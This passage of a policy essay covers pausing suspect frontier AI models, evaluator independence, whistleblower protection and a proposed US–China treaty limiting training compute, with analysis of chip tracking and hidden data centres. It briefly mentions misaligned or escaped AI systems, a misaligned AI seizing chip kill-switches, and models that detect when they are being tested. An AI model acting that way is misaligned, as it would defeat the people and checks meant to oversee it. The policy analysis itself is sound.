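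The government project could pause training faster because it would need only suspicion to do so. This would also produce more false alarms in the first hours, and an employee could raise false alarms to sabotage the work. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour would limit both problems. Restarting the model would be harder, because she suggests that this should also require more than a simple majority. If the Board had five members and a two-thirds rule, any two could keep training paused.

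### Independence and expertise

Companies would hire and pay the private evaluators under both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, which gives evaluators a reason to keep their clients happy. Few companies are large enough to meet the FRONTIER Act's highest threshold, so losing one client could ruin an evaluator. As partial safeguards under the bill, an evaluator could lose its licence if its plan misled officials or it missed a serious failure, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether evaluators were still independent. The bill would also protect evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Few organisations might take the work without that protection, but it leaves the threat of losing a licence as the main deterrent to poor evaluations. A regulator that assigned evaluators to companies and paid them from a common fee would remove much of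 the conflict of interest.

Companies can also influence the rules. Anthropic's draft included a requirement to go to a judge, which would have helped the company in June. But some in the industry attacked the audits and data-sharing in an earlier House draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Companies are therefore unlikely to have wanted those duties as protection against competition.

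The government could guard against capture by doing the evaluations itself, but it has few people who can. Higher pay, a larger CAISI and short-term postings from research institutes would help, but not quickly, because training and security clearances take time. Hastings-Woodhouse also warns against treating a strong publication record as enough to qualify someone for her Board, citing a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. Choosing people for their familiarity with those ideas also has a drawback, because researchers who specialise in catastrophic risk may be more inclined than others to find it.

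### Secrecy and concentrated power

Some secrecy is necessary, because a published account of a model's faults could help thieves or hackers. But secrecy also makes bad news easier to hide. The FRONTIER Act would keep incident reports confidential but require companies to publish a redacted version of each assessment and explain what they had removed. Officials could demand the full text. IFP generally favours public disclosure, with exceptions for the most sensitive findings.

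A government project would be far more secret, and outside researchers could not check its claims. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal dissent process modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which three people outside the dissenter's chain of command review the case. Dissenters could stay anonymous by having someone else represent them, since fear of retaliation has often stopped employees of other agencies from using such procedures. Existing law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", but that would be hard to prove when a model only might be misaligned. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

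These measures would not help much if the people at the top wanted to hide the problem. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, the President could order a halt, but could also abuse control of the only superintelligence. She limits the Board to questions of technical safety so that it does not become too powerful, and treats the wider danger as outside the scope of her paper. That is a large omission for anyone deciding whether to create the project. Having several private companies, each watched by the others and by a regulator, would at least make it harder for one person to gain that much power.

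A law that leaves the companies independent can still put too much power in one office. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a company that had offended the White House or spare one that had pleased it. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. Written findings, expiry dates and court review would make an unjustified suspension hard to sustain, but they would not prevent an unjustified refusal to act, because a Secretary who did nothing would not have to write a finding.

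### Delay that helps a rival

China is an estimated four to eight months behind, so a 45-day suspension would use up roughly a fifth to two-fifths of the lead if the suspect model were the only one that mattered. A provisional order followed by one 90-day order would last about four and a half months, longer than the lowest estimate of the lead.

Those figures overstate how much ground the United States would lose to China, because an emergency order would apply to only one developer. Other American companies could continue, and the country might keep most of its lead. But the order would also achieve less, since a second company using similar methods might soon have the same fault. Extending the halt to every American developer would remove that danger at home, but the country would then lose as much ground as the figures suggest.

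Agreeing on thresholds in advance would save companies and officials weeks of argument, and an embedded evaluator could tell a false alarm from a real one sooner. But American inspectors cannot order a halt in China, and IFP concedes that enforcing limits only at home may put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones.

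## Proposals for an international slowdown

An agreement between the United States and China could remove the disadvantage of slowing down alone by holding both countries' developers to the same limits. The two governments would have to settle what to limit, how to check compliance, how to respond to a breach and when to lift the restrictions. Most published proposals deal with only some of these questions.

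The fullest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a complete treaty text with commentary. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues defend the plan in a shorter paper with the same title, presented at a conference in 2026. They doubt that developers will solve the alignment problem before building superintelligence, and they admit that neither the United States nor China yet has the political will for such an agreement.

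### What the MIRI draft would limit

The main limits apply to the amount of computation in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
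- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal.
- Further training of a model that predates the agreement is illegal above 10²³.

The limits MIRI proposes are below what developers already use. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴. MIRI's researchers would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which, including MIRI's, cap the compute used for training. The other three caps are less strict. One is 10²⁵ FLOP and two are 10²⁷, a thousand times MIRI's limit of 10²⁴.

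Limiting computation would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. The draft would therefore also restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. MIRI estimates that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to monitor. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse this power, but think that less dangerous than letting the few people who run one company control a superintelligence.

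Any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Private owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, but smaller clusters might have to move. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so people with fewer chips could add little to the risk.

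People could keep using existing chatbots. Developers could continue working on specialised systems, such as those for medical diagnosis or self-driving cars. The agreement's technical staff could exempt safe projects even from the upper limit.

The agreement would allow existing models to keep running, which is a problem for officials who already have a suspect system. Scher and colleagues designed it to stop dangerous systems before anyone trains them. They accept that if a system could cause a catastrophe just by running, or could automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control its use, with more invasive checks. In August 2025, MIRI thought existing models did not obviously have such abilities. That judgement is now out of date, since AI systems do a growing share of the work of improving AI. Officials responding to a suspect system would need a further rule requiring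 its owner to seal or delete its weights, and some way to show the other side that no copy remained.

### Control and duration

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. Either could also veto decisions by the technical staff who run the inspections and update the rules. In an emergency, the head of the technical staff could change the limits for 30 days without the Council's approval.

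The agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have succeeded for several years and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence, among other conditions. They think this could take decades. A country could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters during that time. A government that wanted to resume the race would be unlikely to comply. MIRI's commentary mentions switches that would let each government permanently disable the other's chips, which would be a stronger deterrent. But if hackers or a misaligned AI gained control of the switches, both countries could lose their data centres.

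### Narrower designs

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed, is much shorter. As quoted by Scher and colleagues, it calls for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". A government could adopt that goal without accepting MIRI's numbers. But the quoted wording does not specify how many scientists make a consensus or which country's public has to agree. A ban on superintelligence alone would also let developers build systems just short of it. The MIRI draft covers earlier steps too, because nobody knows where superintelligence begins.

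Governments could also prepare for a slowdown before agreeing to one. The company employees who signed the July 2026 letter wanted help developing ways to pace automated AI research. The United States and China could develop some of these tools together, such as chips that report what they are running. Working jointly would let each side check that the other had not built in a back door. But the tools would not slow anything until both governments agreed to use them.

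An agreement to report incidents, like the one Washington and Beijing are discussing, would not limit development, but it could help a government learn of an escaped system in time to protect its networks. Over several years, it could also produce a record of accidents that both governments accept, which might persuade a sceptical leader more than a rival's warning would.

Shared safety research is probably the easiest form of cooperation to start. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents an agenda from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei who took part as individuals. Its priorities include tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and ways to check the work of AI systems that oversee other AI systems. Casper and Mindermann say that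 sharing much of this research, except for sensitive intellectual property, would have "little to no competitive cost".

The Singapore agenda contains no limits on development and describes itself as "not a policy document". It could still help in a crisis, because Chinese officials would have more reason to believe a warning from a test that their own scientists had helped design.

These measures could be steps toward a treaty. One possible path in the MIRI draft begins with joint declarations and research on verification. The two governments then exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems and give notice of large training runs. They test inspections and negotiate limits only after taking these steps.

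### Locating data centres

Verification would start with the largest data centres, because they are the easiest to find. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones.

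The table combines their findings about visibility with MIRI's assumptions about how fast the chips work.

| Size of site, in H100-equivalents | How easy it is to find | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to perform 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 3 years |
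| 10,000 | Usually visible to satellites, unless the owner hides it | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide, but not impossible | 3 hours | 12 days |

A country with 1,000 hidden chips could exceed MIRI's limit in under two weeks. With today's methods, the resulting model would probably not be dangerous, since many existing models took more computation to train. A run a hundred times larger would take three years on 1,000 chips but only four months on 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They add that their estimate of what satellites can find depends on a single public study, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

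### Accounting for chips

Inspectors would also compare the number of chips they found with the number that manufacturers had made. Using public information, the research institute Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which is still enough for ten of the largest sites in the table. Knowing who owns a chip also does not show where it is. Epoch AI has identified the data centres that house about 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for large data centres.

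New chips are easier to track because only a few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could count chips at the factory and track them to a declared data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this to be more reliable than looking for secret data centres.

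Taiwan's disputed status would complicate a treaty with China. Taiwan admits international nuclear inspectors even though it does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and MIRI suggests copying that arrangement. China is developing its own chip industry, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

### Inspecting workloads

Inspectors who know where the chips are would still have to find out what the chips are being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "workload" to mean a program, particularly one running on a cluster of computers. Inspectors would have to distinguish permitted workloads, such as answering users' questions, from prohibited ones, such as training a large new model.

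Some verification methods could start as soon as governments admitted inspectors, who could count the chips, install cameras and measure power use. Training currently requires chips to exchange much more data than answering questions does, so inspectors could make large-scale training impractical by requiring slow connections between chips. They could also rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they were still unsure, they could have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off.

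Reliable remote monitoring of AI chips does not exist yet. MIRI cites an estimate that chips able to monitor themselves and resist tampering by a competent state would take two to five years to develop. Manufacturers would then need time to produce them or modify existing chips. It is also unclear how well inspectors could tell when someone was using an existing model to help design a more dangerous one. An agreement in the next year or two would therefore depend mainly on people monitoring data centres in person, or on switching the chips off.

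### Whistleblowers and surprise inspections

Hidden data centres need staff, and some may be alarmed by what they are building. The MIRI draft would void confidentiality agreements that stop employees from reporting violations, forbid retaliation against them and their families, and offer them asylum. Governments could also pay informants, though this might look like bribing another country's citizens. But a smaller site would have fewer potential informants, and even a large programme can stay hidden for years, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did.

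A government that received a credible report could request a surprise inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's approval. Each country could face up to 20 such inspections a year. But every Council member must approve an inspection, so the United States or China could veto one on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and each country could still rely on its own intelligence. Even so, an American official would have good reason to ask for a fixed number of inspections that China could not block.

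### The problem of secrets

An inspection thorough enough to detect cheating may also expose secrets that a government needs to protect. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this places AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI can look identical from outside, so inspectors would have to examine algorithms and training data. Because AI is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, inspectors could learn about military weaknesses and trade secrets. By contrast, an inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's conventional forces. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

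Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies would agree to make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. They could do this with separate hardware, digital watermarks or special safety procedures. There is a partial precedent in the Cold War, when the superpowers put nuclear missiles in underground silos but kept launching civilian rockets from above ground. They did this for practical reasons, but it made the two easier to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe think companies might join to keep access to lucrative markets and government resources.

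Their remedy would make it easier to limit military uses of AI but would do little about misalignment, because a dangerous system could come from a civilian laboratory. To verify a slowdown, inspectors mainly need to know whether anyone is training a large new model. They can count chips, check how the chips are connected, or confirm that a machine is off without learning how a model works. The MIRI draft would also allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites.

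The conflict is worse for the medium-sized training runs that the draft permits, because developers would have to show inspectors all their code and data. Governments might prefer to ban those runs too. A complete halt could therefore require less disclosure than a partial slowdown, although it would require greater sacrifices in other ways.

### Objections and replies

Better algorithms could make the limits obsolete. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four, few enough to fit in one or two shipping containers. A single discovery could speed this up. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed to about a seventh. The draft would restrict research on such algorithms,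 but Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question of how much such a ban would slow progress to future work. A few people with ordinary computers could also work on new approaches unnoticed, so the agreement might not last the decades that MIRI wants.

A country could also run a secret project. Scher and colleagues argue that a large one would be hard to hide from satellites, informants and spies all at once. But they concede that leaders might have to choose between the risk that a hidden project succeeds and the risk of leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

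Countries outside the agreement would be less of a threat at first. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause with China might last a couple of years before anyone else caught up. They propose using that time to persuade other countries to join. Only members could buy chips, which would be a strong incentive because so few companies make the best ones. The incentive would weaken as other countries learned to make chips or manage with fewer.

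Enforcing an agreement could cause the war it is supposed to prevent. As a last resort, the MIRI draft would allow cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes against any country trying to build superintelligence, even a non-member. The attacker would have to explain publicly its targets and when it would stop, and members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as evidence that states already act this way. They think written rules would discourage abuse.

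Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the precedent is weak evidence about a strike on China or the United States. Neither would be likely to keep a promise not to retaliate after missiles had hit its territory. The most believable threat either could make against the other would be to resume development. That threat would work only if both kept enough chips and staff to restart quickly, which would also make it easier for either to break the agreement.

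A long halt would also delay medical and economic benefits from more capable AI. Scher and colleagues reply that specialised AI could still provide some of these benefits, and that even a 10 percent risk of extinction is unacceptable. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could reasonably disagree. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a pause of about five years might substantially reduce the danger but might not be enough. A renewable five-year agreement would be easier to accept, but each side might spend the fifth year preparing to race.

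### What would make an agreement better than a lead

An official who refused an imperfect agreement would be relying on an American lead of perhaps four to eight months. The agreement could miss some violations as long as it revealed serious cheating before China gained an advantage that the United States could not overcome. If China had 10,000 hidden chips, that could mean finding them within weeks.

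The official would first want China's declared number of chips to match an independent American estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten cite public figures that attribute about 1.1 million chips to China. If those chips are roughly as powerful as H100s, inspectors would have to account for 99 percent of them to be sure that fewer than about 10,000 were missing. No public count is nearly that accurate. An official who thought loss of control likely could accept a less accurate count, since RAND's model implies that restraint requires less confidence in the rival when the danger is greater.

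Trials could show how quickly inspectors find hidden chips. Each government could hide a few small clusters on its own territory, let the other side look for them and record how long it took. The results would be more useful than either government's assurances, and a trial would not require anyone to stop training. But a trial would take months to arrange, so governments would have to start planning it before a crisis.

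The order of steps would matter too, as it did in the Baruch Plan. Neither country should have to switch off most of its chips before it has seen the other do something similar. Each could start by switching off one comparable data centre, with foreign inspectors present, and then add more. If China refused to continue, the United States could switch its data centres back on. MIRI's 120-day deadline for bringing chips into declared facilities might be too long. If the United States stopped training at the start while China delayed until the deadline, it could lose half of an eight-month lead, or all of a four-month one.

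China's willingness to admit inspectors to its most sensitive data centres would be better evidence of its intentions than another statement about human control of AI. China would expect the same access to American data centres. The United States has more of the best chips, so if inspectors missed 1 percent of each country's supply, the United States would have more hidden chips.
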